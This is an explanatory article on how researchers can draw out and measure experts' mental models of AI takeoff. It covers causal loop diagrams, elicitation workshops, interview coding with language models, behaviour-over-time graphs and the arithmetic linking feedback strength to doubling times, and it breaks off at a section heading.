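# Measuring what experts believe about AI takeoff, and whether asking changes their beliefs

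## What is AI takeoff, and what does it mean to have a mental model of it?

AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems contribute enough to AI research to change the pace of AI progress, whether slowly or quickly. Most of it is still in the future, so companies and governments that prepare for it have to rely on experts' expectations about what will drive it, what could hold it back, and how quickly it will happen. Researchers who try to record these expectations use tools from psychology, economics and system dynamics, a field that studies how the parts of a system affect one another over time.

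The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that outdid people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines. It would therefore design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The phrase now usually means a takeoff in which AI improving AI makes progress accelerate strongly, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for the mathematical extreme in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI systems can keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

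Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that "takeoff" also has competing meanings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines its speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with decades or centuries counting as slow, months or years as moderate, and minutes to days as fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines it by economic growth. He calls takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, which would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. An expert's prediction of a "slow takeoff" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition she is using.

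By late 2026, AI does a good deal of the work of AI research, mostly under human direction. The closest outside look is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which the non-profit evaluator spent eleven weeks examining the AI company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and credited roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the gain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At OpenAI, agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on their own) completed an estimated 46% of research tasks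 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

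### Loops, stocks and delays

A neighbourhood café has all the parts that system dynamics uses. The number of regular customers is a stock, a quantity that builds up or drains away and can be counted at any moment. New regulars per week are a flow into the stock, and regulars lost per week are a flow out. Regulars tell their friends about the café, and some of those friends become regulars and tell their own friends. This is a reinforcing loop, a closed chain of causes that amplifies a change. It also amplifies decline, since fewer regulars tell fewer friends, and so fewer new customers come.

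More regulars also make the queue longer, which puts newcomers off. This is a balancing loop, because it counteracts the change that started it. There are also delays. The owner notices the queue, advertises for a second barista and spends a month training her, and by then some customers may have gone elsewhere.

A causal loop diagram shows this as a few phrases joined by arrows. Arrows run from "regulars" to "word of mouth", from "word of mouth" to "new customers", and from "new customers" back to "regulars", each with a plus sign. A plus means that, other things equal, the effect moves in the same direction as its cause, and a minus means it moves in the opposite direction. A second path runs from "regulars" to "queue length" with a plus, and from "queue length" to "new customers" with a minus. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of minus signs and reinforcing if it has an even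 number or none.

A behaviour-over-time graph of the same café plots the number of regulars over time. The curve climbs gently, then steeply while word of mouth dominates, then flattens as the queue puts people off. The diagram does not determine the shape of this curve, because the same arrows and signs would give a curve that hardly rises if people disliked queues more. Researchers who want to know what somebody expects therefore have reason to ask for both the diagram and the graph.

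### The loops that could drive takeoff, and the brakes on them

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe three reinforcing loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI systems find better training algorithms, data and other techniques, which produce better AI systems that find further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Better designs give more computing power per chip, which developers use to train and run more capable AI that improves chip designs further. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, and the extra chips are used to train AI that designs better robots.

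| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates progress by itself | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print new chips | About 65% | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5 orders of magnitude, or 14 with all the sun's energy |

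An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, here in "effective compute", which counts gains in software efficiency as if they were extra computing power. Davidson and his co-authors call the figures very rough, and the chances don't account for human obstacles such as regulation or war. They expect AI to take over the software work first and the factory work last. Software work comes first because it is entirely virtual and the labs can generate the data they need to automate it. Later loops would add to earlier ones, so if software alone is too weak to produce an intelligence explosion, software and chip design together might produce one, or all three loops might, though it would start more slowly.

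Progress jumps when AI first closes a loop by taking over the work. Whether it then accelerates depends on how many doublings of performance come from each doubling of research effort. If it is more than one, the next round starts with more than twice the effort and finishes sooner. If it is less than one, each round takes longer than the last and progress slows. For software, Forethought cites a central estimate of 1.2 doublings with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both outcomes.

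The factors that slow takeoff work in different ways. Ideas get harder to find through a balancing loop, in which each discovery leaves fewer easy ones and the next takes more effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has required ever more research. Training time delays each cycle of the software loop without weakening the loop itself. Scarce compute can limit the loop from outside, because a lab with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments, however good its automated researchers are. High-quality data may also run short, as may human judgement if AI can do only some parts of research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds energy supply and the speed at which people can review what AI writes. As takeoff proceeds, another reinforcing loop may ease some of these shortages, because more capable AI earns revenue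 that pays for chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to compare the feedback loops that speed up AI progress with the factors that slow it down. On their rough calculation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain over a period in which its models rose 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and probably less, since the fourfold figure is probably too high. The calculation dates from September 2026, before METR's report, but METR's doubling does not overturn it, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if such inputs stayed constant. Cunningham and colleagues think the 9% figure is rising.

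An expert's diagram of takeoff might have plus arrows from "AI capability" to "research done by AI", from there to "algorithmic improvements", and then back to "AI capability", with a double stroke across the last arrow to mark the months that training takes. Another plus arrow would run from "algorithmic improvements" to "difficulty of remaining ideas", and a minus arrow would run back. Diagrams like this are known to blur stocks and flows. Improvements are a flow, and even a shrinking flow adds to the stock of good algorithms, but a reader could take the plus sign to mean that the stock shrinks too. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by marking accumulation with a separate symbol. Two experts who accept every arrow in the diagram could still draw different matching graphs of the pace of progress by year, one with a line that bends steadily upward from 2027 and the other with a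 hump that sinks back by 2030.

### What a mental model is

System dynamics has always relied on people's mental models, but for a long time its practitioners did not agree on what a mental model was. They disagreed about whether mental models were deeply ingrained or fleeting, and whether they were extremely simple or "not simple". In *Mental Models Concepts for System Dynamics Research*, Doyle and Ford (1997) collected these contradictions and proposed defining a mental model of a dynamic system as a "relatively enduring and accessible, but limited ..." of a set of interrelated stocks and flows outside the mind. The representation preserves the structure that the person perceives in them.

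Nearly every word in the definition excludes something. "Enduring" rules out a picture that someone assembles on the spot to solve a problem and then forgets, although details of a mental model may change within seconds. "Accessible" rules out whatever a person cannot report by looking inward. "Limited" restricts the model's size. It must fit into short-term memory, which holds about seven chunks of information, though an expert can pack more into each chunk. It must also have at least two variables and two causal links, so "AI will speed up AI research" is only an assumption or a belief. It becomes a small mental model when the speaker adds that faster research will in turn produce better AI.

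Doyle and Ford's definition is hard to apply to takeoff because it requires a mental model to represent something external, and neither a fully automated chip industry nor an AI that designs its successor unaided exists. In *Friendly amendment*, Lane (1999) welcomed the definition but argued that people can also have mental models of things that so far exist only in their minds, such as systems they plan or desire. He was thinking more of design than of forecasting, but his amendment fits takeoff well. Without it, much of what experts think about takeoff would not count as a mental model. Lane also objected to Doyle and Ford's proposal to call the diagrams that researchers draw "cognitive maps", because the term already had another meaning.

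Doyle and Ford's insistence on the word "internal" matters most for measurement, because what an expert believes, what she reports, and what is true of AI can all differ. In a 2025 METR trial that Sarma and colleagues recount, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In informal polls in 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that they were around 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because people had given them with little effort. The answers may not even match what the staff would have said after an hour's thought.

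Doyle and Ford, drawing on the psychologist Donald Norman, list other ways a person's report of their own mental model can go wrong. People may not know what their model contains, may invent an explanation when asked, or may shade their answer towards what they think the researcher wants. A diagram that the researcher draws afterwards is further removed, since it shows the researcher's understanding of the expert's model. Even a perfect diagram would show only what the expert thinks. Checking whether the expert is right requires separate evidence, and for takeoff much of that evidence is not yet available.

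### Why one number is not enough

Most forecasts of AI record a date or a probability, which can hide different expectations about how AI will develop. Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement over timelines to separate questions: whether present methods can reach general intelligence, how fast capability would grow after that, and how fast the economy would absorb it. Someone who expects rapid technical progress and slow economic change can forecast the same year for the transformation of the economy as someone who expects the reverse.

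The reaction to METR's doubling is a current example. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a commentary by an OpenAI employee, describes sceptics who attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but training is only one use of the chips a lab buys. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same figure. Linch argues that AI speeds up only the research work and that research has steep diminishing returns, so a doubling of overall progress means that research has sped up by far more than double. If Anthropic's spending on chips levelled off, the sceptics would expect progress to slow down again, while on Linch's account much of the gain should remain.

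Two experts can give the same forecast for different reasons and then respond differently to the same news. Suppose that Ana and Ben both give a 30% chance of an intelligence explosion by 2032. Both think it requires a strong enough software loop and enough compute for experiments, and both treat these conditions as independent. Ana gives the loop a 90% chance and the compute a one-in-three chance, while Ben gives the reverse. Each multiplies the two probabilities to get 30%. If chips then become so plentiful that the doubt about compute disappears, Ana's forecast should rise to 90% and Ben's to 33%. An interviewer who had recorded only the original forecasts would see that Ana's had changed much more than Ben's but could not tell why.

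## How can an expert's view of the causes be drawn out?

An interviewer who wants to know why Ana and Ben would react differently to plentiful chips has to find out what each of them thinks causes what. In some procedures, the expert draws a diagram of these causes and effects. In others, a researcher draws it from what the expert has said, so the expert doesn't have to learn a notation, but the researcher's own ideas can affect the result. These procedures have mostly been used in fields such as chip design, public health and food policy, and very little in AI.

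### One relationship at a time

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation to Improve Mental and Formal Models* (Ford and Sterman, 1997) describes a detailed procedure for a single arrow. Ford and Sterman worked with engineers and managers developing a computer chip, and wanted to know how much of one stage people could start before completing an earlier one. Experienced engineers know such things without having put them into words, so drawing the relationship straight away is hard. Ford and Sterman therefore split the task into smaller steps.

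The facilitator first explains the model's purpose and which relationship the session will cover, and defines both quantities and their units. She then goes through finished examples from a more familiar field. Ford and Sterman used the steel frame of a ten-storey building, where each floor must be up before the crew can start the next. They showed several examples with different curves so that the engineers would be less likely to copy one.

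The experts then work alone. They spend three to five minutes picturing the process, with their eyes closed if they like, and write rough notes that tell the story. Next they fill in a table of anchor points, which are values that must hold by definition or that they are confident about, and give a reason for each. In the steel example, one anchor point is that when 10% of the frame is up, 20% is either finished or ready to start. Finally they plot these points on a graph and draw the curve between them, explaining any sharp bends.

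Afterwards the facilitator puts the curves side by side, and the experts explain their curves and look for the reasons they differ. She does not push them to agree. In one session, a marketing representative thought designers could do most of their work while the product's specifications were still vague. The designer and the design manager thought designers needed about half the specifications before they could do much. Over most of the range, the marketer's and the designer's estimates differed by more than half of the total design work. Ford and Sterman report that the discussion helped the two groups understand their earlier conflicts.

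The seven workshops had two to five participants each and took 45 minutes on average. Each covered one relationship, and together they produced 23 individual estimates. Describing a relationship in several formats lets experts notice when their story and their curve don't match, and one process engineer redrew a curve after finding that part of it was impossible. The procedure can also add to an expert's view. One participant could not picture the process until the facilitator helped break it into units, and those units may have shaped the curve the participant then drew. Ford and Sterman did not compare their procedure with a plain interview, so nobody knows how much the extra steps improve the answers.

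A takeoff researcher could use this method to draw out how an expert thinks the speed of research depends on the share of research tasks that AI does. If the expert measures speed relative to research without AI, one anchor point is fixed, because the speed is 1 when the share is zero. At a share of 100%, she has to judge how much scarce compute would still limit the speed. The curve between these points would show whether she expects most of the gain at low shares or only when AI takes over the last human tasks. It would not show when any of this happens, because its horizontal axis is the share of tasks, not time.

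### Drawing the whole diagram

Group workshops cover a wider range of causes and effects. Participants name them, a facilitator keeps the discussion going, and the session ends with a shared diagram. In *Exploring and Mapping Expert Views on the Mechanisms Contributing to Patients' Demand*, researchers used such sessions to find out why patients ask for low-value care, which does them little good. The sessions produced rough diagrams of words and arrows, which the researchers redrew as causal loop diagrams. Experts often began by linking a factor directly to patients' demand and later described a longer path with intermediate steps. The researchers gave priority to the longer path because it was more detailed and had usually come up after some thought. That makes sense for a model of health care, but a researcher who wants to know what the experts believed before the session would have to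 keep the first version as well.

A large project can take months. *Causal knowledge engineering* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes remote workshops on COVID-19 that ran from March to July 2020. The modellers ran the process and built the graphs, while the experts supplied knowledge and checked the results. Research was coming out so quickly that the modellers had to keep revising the graphs, and the pool of experts changed during the project. Takeoff researchers would face the same difficulties. If different people attend in spring and autumn, a change in the group's diagram doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

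The COVID-19 team also added links by inference. For example, if infection can put virus into the blood, and virus in the blood can injure organs directly, then infection can cause direct organ injury, even if no expert has said so. This reasoning is sound about the disease but is weak evidence about any one expert's mental model, because people do not always draw the conclusions that follow from what they know.

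An expert can also draw the diagram alone, starting from a blank sheet or a list of variables. The facilitator explains the symbols and then says little. This is probably the quickest way to get a whole diagram because there is no transcript to code, but the notation is harder than it looks. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025), where SD stands for system dynamics, notes that novices sometimes need many rounds of practice. The plus sign often confuses them when both quantities are falling. A wrong sign on an expert's diagram may therefore be a notation mistake rather than an odd belief.

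The type of diagram can also rule out links that the expert wants to include. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (Wilkerson and Smith, 2018) gives an example from food policy. Experts said that a lack of food harms health, and one added that illness brings medical bills that leave less money for food. Together, these links form a loop, which Bayesian networks, a common type of diagram for working with probabilities, do not allow. The modeller can drop the second link, draw a line without a direction, or give each variable a separate copy for each period, so that health this year affects income next year. In a diagram of takeoff, dropping such a link could leave out the effect of better AI on AI research.

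Wilkerson and Smith also recommend checking for missing arrows, by asking whether the expert could learn anything more about one quantity from another. In their example, the modeller asks whether knowing a neighbourhood's income would help the expert judge its use of government benefits. The expert might then realise that income determines who is eligible, and add an arrow. It is hard to say whether that link was part of the expert's thinking before the question.

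### Turning talk into a diagram

Experts who would rather talk than draw can answer an open question, such as what will happen to the pace of AI research and why. The interviewer asks them to go on or to explain but avoids suggesting causes. Other people then code the transcript and turn it into a diagram, which takes them a long time but needs little of the expert's time beyond the interview. Newberry and Carhart (2024) had 123 interviews about urban development to code. Their paper, *Constructing causal loop diagrams from large interview data sets*, compares four variations of a method that mixed manual and partly automated coding.

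Coders need a rule for what counts as a variable. *Farming system dynamics and sustainability pathways in three districts of Jimma zone*, a study from Ethiopia, counted any noun or short phrase for something that participants said changed over time, responded to other things or affected results. Two researchers applied the rule separately to 30% of the transcripts before agreeing on a common list. Coders also need a rule for which relationships to draw as arrows. In *How can health be further integrated in urban development policymaking*, a researcher identified both the relationships that interviewees stated and those they only implied. The researcher and two colleagues combined these into one diagram, and the team checked its structure against quotations from the interviews.

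When a study compares beliefs before and after a course, or between two groups, the coders should not know which transcript is which. A coder who expects a course on feedback to work may find more loops in the later transcripts. Someone else can remove names and dates and shuffle the files, although a remark such as "as we learned last week" will still reveal that a transcript came after the course. People who ran the sessions cannot code them blind. In *Mapping Longitudinal Dynamics of Learning Communities Dealing With Dutch Healthy Weight Approaches*, the groups' own facilitator was one of three people who decided on the signs of the arrows. A facilitator brings useful background knowledge to the coding, but using one as a coder would weaken a study of whether the sessions had changed anyone's views.

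Suppose that an expert gives this invented answer:

> "Better models do more of our research, so we find algorithmic improvements faster, and those give us better models. But all those AI-run projects need experiments, so the queue for chips gets longer, and that holds the improvements back. And the easy ideas are running out."

The variables are model capability, research done by AI, algorithmic improvements, the queue for chips and the number of easy ideas left. The first two sentences give five arrows.

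| The expert's words | Arrow | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| "Better models do more of our research" | Model capability → research done by AI | + |
| "so we find algorithmic improvements faster" | Research done by AI → algorithmic improvements | + |
| "those give us better models" | Algorithmic improvements → model capability | + |
| "so the queue for chips gets longer" | Research done by AI → queue for chips | + |
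| "that holds the improvements back" | Queue for chips → algorithmic improvements | − |

The first three arrows form a reinforcing loop because none has a minus sign. A second loop runs from model capability to research done by AI, the queue for chips, algorithmic improvements, and back to capability. It has one minus sign, so it is balancing. The expert did not mention that training takes months, so the coder should not mark a delay, even though anyone in the field knows there is one.

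Two careful coders could diagram the last sentence differently. One might reason that improvements use up easy ideas and that having fewer easy ideas slows further improvements. This coder would draw a minus arrow from "algorithmic improvements" to "easy ideas left" and a plus arrow back, which makes a second balancing loop. The other might note that the expert never said what was using up the ideas or what would follow, and add "easy ideas left" without any arrows. The first diagram would have seven arrows and three loops, and the second would have five arrows and two loops. The interviewer could have settled the matter by asking "And what happens then?", which invites the expert to continue without suggesting a cause.

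### Why nobody can ask about every arrow

Asking the expert about every possible link would avoid such gaps. Each of *n* variables could affect each of the other *n* − 1, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) possible links. The five variables in the example allow 20, and one coder recorded seven of them and the other five. Twenty variables allow 380. At a minute each, the questions would take more than six hours, and at Ford and Sterman's 45 minutes per relationship they would take 285 hours.

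A missing arrow in an expert's diagram may therefore mean that she thinks there is no effect, that she thinks the effect is too small to include, or that she never considered it. The interviewer can ask about only a few missing arrows, and the best ones to ask about are those that would open or close a loop. In the example, the interviewer could ask whether better models affect the supply of chips, because revenue from AI could pay for more chips and shorten the queue. The answers are easier to compare if every expert gets the same questions. Including a few implausible links would help to identify experts who say yes to everything.

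### Attempts on AI itself

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project set out to map the debates about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its team built a computer model in which boxes represent disputed hypotheses and lines show how the hypotheses affect one another. The model outputs probabilities for different ways that things could go wrong. The team wanted experts to correct the model and eventually supply numbers, but decided that it was too early to ask for numbers. Experts might understand the same term differently or reject it altogether, so if they were asked when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, they might give dates for different events. It was also unclear who counted as an expert, since some questions belonged to machine learning and others to cognitive science or evolutionary biology. The people at the forefront had the least time to spare.

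The team turned to card sorting instead. Participants group cards bearing AI safety terms in any way that seems useful to them. They can add cards, or duplicate one that belongs in two groups, and the interviewer asks for their reasons. This brings out what people mean by the terms before anyone argues about causes, but the groups don't show which factors affect which, or whether they increase or decrease them. When the team described the method, it had tried it only internally and had not found a good way to summarise the results other than lengthy discussion. The project had produced its own team's map of the debates and a plan for consulting others, but had not collected causal diagrams from experts.

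Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, came closer to one. They were looking for early warning signs of major advances in AI, meaning milestones that would unlock many others. They began by interviewing 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what kept machine learning from reaching human-level performance. This was a sensible question, because researchers know the limits of their own methods better than they know the route to general intelligence. Cremer and Whittlestone turned the limits into milestones, drew arrows between them and picked three candidate "canaries": a flexible memory, the ability to reason about things that cannot be observed directly, and a way of representing information as separate parts that a system can recombine.

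The experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the map shows their own view of which milestones depend on which. They call it "far from definitive". In the full procedure they propose, experts would either draw individual graphs and merge them through discussion or build one together, voting where they could not agree. Voting would settle the final diagram but would drop the minority's arrows, which researchers studying disagreement about takeoff would most want to keep. The arrows show only that progress on one milestone allows progress on another, so unlike those in a causal loop diagram, they cannot represent something that slows progress, such as ideas getting harder to find.

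### Language models as coders

Hand coding limits how many interviews a study can use, but language models can now do part of the coding. In *From text to map* (2024), Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues reported that their program found about 60% of the links in two sets of texts. One set was 30 people's written answers, which three modellers had coded by hand.

Schoenberg and colleagues gave 11 models a simpler task in March 2025. Each text was made up of sentences like "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", with nonsense words for X and Y so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. On average the models got 49.6% of the 24 texts entirely right, while two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o1, got all of them right. GPT-4o found every link but failed 14 texts because it marked links as negative instead of positive when both quantities were falling. Human beginners also have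 trouble with this case. By May 2026 seven newer models were passing between 83% and 100% of such tests (Metcalf and Schoenberg, 2026, *BEAMS*). The labs have released stronger models since.

The test texts are tidier than the way experts talk. They contain no complicated grammar and no correlations that a reader could mistake for causes. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, used the same tests and found that models had particular trouble when the text left out a step between a cause and its effect. People often leave out such steps. For example, someone who says that more chips will mean better models has skipped the experiments and the training in between.

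The seven models did much worse when they had to diagram a real-world problem and include the causes experts consider essential. Each passed at most one of the three tests (0% to 33%). These low scores matter less for coding interviews, because a coder's job is to record what the expert said. A model that filled in mechanisms she had left out would make her seem better informed than she was. Models have read a great deal about takeoff and may well add its familiar feedback loops to an interview that does not contain them, an error that tests with nonsense words cannot detect.

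Repeated interviews create another problem if a model updates the previous diagram instead of starting afresh. Leitch found that models running on the researcher's own computer often dropped old links and invented new loops. In a study of changing beliefs, these errors would look as if the expert had changed her mind. Coding each interview separately would avoid the updating problem. Researchers may still have reason to use local models, because staff at one AI company may not want their interviews sent to another. The best local model passed 77% of the 53 tests, against 89% for the best online model.

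Models can also disagree about the same text. Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026), in *The Agentic Leash*, had two models map a newspaper essay on AI by the former US diplomat Henry Kissinger and his co-authors. Each model lists the nouns, keeps those that can rise or fall, then checks every pair for a causal link, quoting the text as evidence. A model can check all 380 pairs of 20 variables this way, but only against what the author wrote. Given the same essay and instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15 variables and GPT-4.1 found 20. The combined map has 24, so the two models shared only 11. Such differences do not always matter. In a smaller test on one paragraph, Panda and colleagues simulated a person's map and a model's map. The two maps had different variables and arrows but settled into the same repeating cycle.

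Results on other real material are also mixed. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to reproduce a diagram of an obesity-prevention programme. GPT-4 found a richer set of loops than the original had, but sometimes got the direction of an arrow wrong. Causal Map (2025), which makes software for this kind of coding, recommends using language models as low-level assistants to find causal claims, not to build the whole causal model. *Modeling the dynamics of complex systems* warns that even a correctly identified claim may be irrelevant. For example, an expert who says she joined a lab because it had more chips has made a causal claim, but it does not belong in a diagram of takeoff.

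Someone therefore has to check the results, preferably without seeing the model's answers first. In *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026), a person did this for 20 diagrams about racial and gender inequality. The person and the model initially agreed on 17 to 19 of them, depending on which feature they counted. In one case, the person overlooked two paths that the model found. In another, the model gave counts for a diagram that the person considered unreadable.

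## How can an expert's expected course of takeoff be drawn out?

A behaviour-over-time graph can show how fast an expert expects AI to improve, and when, which a causal diagram does not. Asking for one is the usual way to get this information in system dynamics. The procedures for drawing these graphs come mostly from public health, and takeoff researchers would have to adapt them.

### Drawing the curve

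*Using Behavior Over Time Graphs to Spur Systems Thinking* (Calancie, Anderson and colleagues, 2018) describes five steps for graphing how a quantity changes over time. The group agrees on a problem, and each person picks a quantity that reflects it. They sketch how the quantity has changed and write the causes beside the bends in the curve. Then they extend the curve into the future under different conditions, such as a new policy or a recession, and explain their graphs to one another. Organisers usually allow at least 15 minutes for instructions and 45 for the activity. When Calancie and colleagues ran a session for 101 people working on maternal and child health, members of the same team sometimes drew different quantities. One team wanted to graph racism in its state but ran out of time before it could settle on a measure.

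Such freedom is fine in a workshop meant to start a discussion, but researchers who want to compare experts need to fix the quantity beforehand. "AI progress" is too vague, because it could mean how capable AI is or how quickly it is improving. Even a precise measure can mislead. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by a program's odds against a fixed opponent. METR's "time horizon", which is based on how long people need for the tasks that an AI can complete, could go to infinity if AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if people were still better at other things.

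One workable quantity for the expert to plot is software efficiency, meaning the computing power developers needed for a fixed level of performance at the end of 2026 divided by what they need at a later date, so the curve starts at 1. The vertical axis can rise in factors of ten, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The facilitator has to explain this carefully, because an expert who forgets it may draw an upward bend when she means ordinary exponential growth. The horizontal axis needs a fixed end date late enough for the slower feedback loops to matter, since new chip factories take years to build.

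The expert then draws alone. *Novel participatory methods for co-building an agent-based model of physical activity* describes the standard procedure, in which the facilitator first shows an example graph. Several examples with different shapes would be safer because people may copy a single one, a concern Ford and Sterman had in their chip workshops. A practice graph would also help. *Use of systems thinking and adapted group model building methods* (Kahkoska, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that 33 older adults and caregivers, across nine workshops on diabetes technology, found drawing on their own the hardest activity. AI researchers are more used to graphs, but they rarely have to draw their own expectations.

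Once the curve is finished, the researcher reads values off it. Suppose that an expert draws a curve with these values:

| End of year | Software efficiency | Growth during the year | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | – | – |
| 2027 | 4 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| 2028 | 20 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| 2029 | 60 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 2030 | 120 | 2-fold | 12 months |

The expert expects progress to speed up until 2028 and then slow down, with efficiency rising throughout. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists five features of such a curve worth knowing: how suddenly AI takes over the research, how much faster progress is at first, whether it then accelerates, how fast it eventually gets, and where it levels off. Her curve shows a peak rate but no final level, because it is still rising in 2030. To learn how suddenly she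 expects AI to take over, the researcher would need a second graph showing the share of research that AI does.

### Dates, ranges and probabilities

A question about dates gives only one point on the curve. If the researcher had asked this expert when software efficiency would reach 10, she would have said the middle of 2028. Someone who expected steady exponential growth could give the same date, yet his curve would reach about 350 by the end of 2030, nearly three times as high as hers. A probability question covers a single threshold. In the "threefold acceleration" question, for example, the expert gives the chance that AI progress becomes three times as fast. Such questions are easier to score once the outcome is known and, unlike a single line, they show how uncertain the expert is.

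To add uncertainty to the graph, the facilitator can ask the expert to draw a lower and an upper curve, marking the 10th and 90th percentiles for each year. In any given year, she should see a 10% chance that the true value falls below the lower curve and a 10% chance that it rises above the upper one. Neither curve has to be a course of events she expects, because the upper limits for 2028 and 2032 may come from different scenarios. The central curve may also show a path she thinks unlikely. For example, if she thinks an explosion and a stall are equally likely, she may draw a line between them. She should instead draw one curve for each scenario and give each a probability.

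In *Eliciting Expectations* (2024), economists tested how far the format of a question changes the answer by asking participants about percentage changes whose true distribution the researchers knew. When participants stated the average directly, their answers were far too high and very noisy. Confidence intervals gave unreliable measures of spread, and participants did better when they built a full distribution. An expert's upper and lower curves resemble confidence intervals, so it would be wise to ask her for a full distribution as well, at two or three dates. Participants reported differences between averages accurately in every format. If that holds for takeoff, the gap between an expert's curve with plentiful chips and her curve with scarce chips may be more trustworthy than the height of either.

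The choice of axes can also affect the result. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) asked people how likely inflation was to fall within various ranges. When they shifted, compressed or widened the ranges, the forecasts moved in the same way, sometimes by several percentage points. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* reports that the same American households gave different inflation forecasts depending on whether the question used ranges or scenarios. The difference was smaller for unemployment. Nobody knows how large these effects would be among AI experts, but a vertical axis that stops at 1,000 could well lead them to draw lower curves. Researchers could check by giving half the experts an axis that runs to a million. In a study with several rounds, each expert should keep the same axes throughout.

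### From causes to a curve

A simple equation shows how the causes in a diagram determine the shape of the curve. Let *A* be the level of AI software, *t* time, and *k* a constant that sets the initial speed:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + *p*)

The left side is the rate at which *A* rises, and ^ marks a power. The number *p* combines two effects. Better AI does more research, which speeds progress up, but the remaining ideas get harder to find, which slows it down. In the economic version that Ord discusses, *p* equals λ − β, where λ is how strongly extra research labour raises the pace and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Usually λ is below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *p* is positive, the first effect is stronger than the second.

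The length of each doubling follows from this. Once *A* has doubled, the next doubling requires an increase twice as large, but the pace is 2^(1 + *p*) times as high at each matching stage. Dividing 2 by 2^(1 + *p*) gives 2^(−*p*), so each doubling takes 2^(−*p*) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the results are:

| | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
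| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| Level after two years | 5.8 | 4 | 3.3 |
| Level after three years | 68 | 8 | 5 |

When *p* is 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them take only about 41 months in total (12 divided by 1 − 0.707). The curve rises without limit as it approaches that date, which is its vertical asymptote. When *p* is 0, growth is exponential. When *p* is −0.5, *A* keeps rising forever, but each doubling takes longer than the last. After two years, the highest curve is less than twice as high as the lowest, so it is hard to infer the expert's view of *p* from a graph that stops there. After three years, the highest curve is more than 13 times as high as the lowest.

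Forethought measures the same balance with a different number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Its central estimate is 1.2. An *r* above 1 corresponds to a *p* above 0, and if doubling research effort doubles the pace, *p* equals 1 − 1/*r*. An *r* of 1.2 then means that each doubling takes about 89% as long as the one before. After a first doubling of 12 months, the asymptote would be about nine years away instead of 41 months. Forethought's range runs from an *r* of 0.4, which would make each doubling take almost three times as long as the last, to 3.6, which would make it take about 61% as long. The evidence Forethought cites for these estimates also varies widely, with an *r* of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem-solving programs.

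A researcher can reverse the calculation and estimate *p* from the doubling times on a drawn curve. No single value fits the curve of the expert whose growth rate peaked in 2028, because its doubling times first shorten and then lengthen. She must expect either *p* to change or something outside the equation to affect growth.

### Why the time around the loop matters

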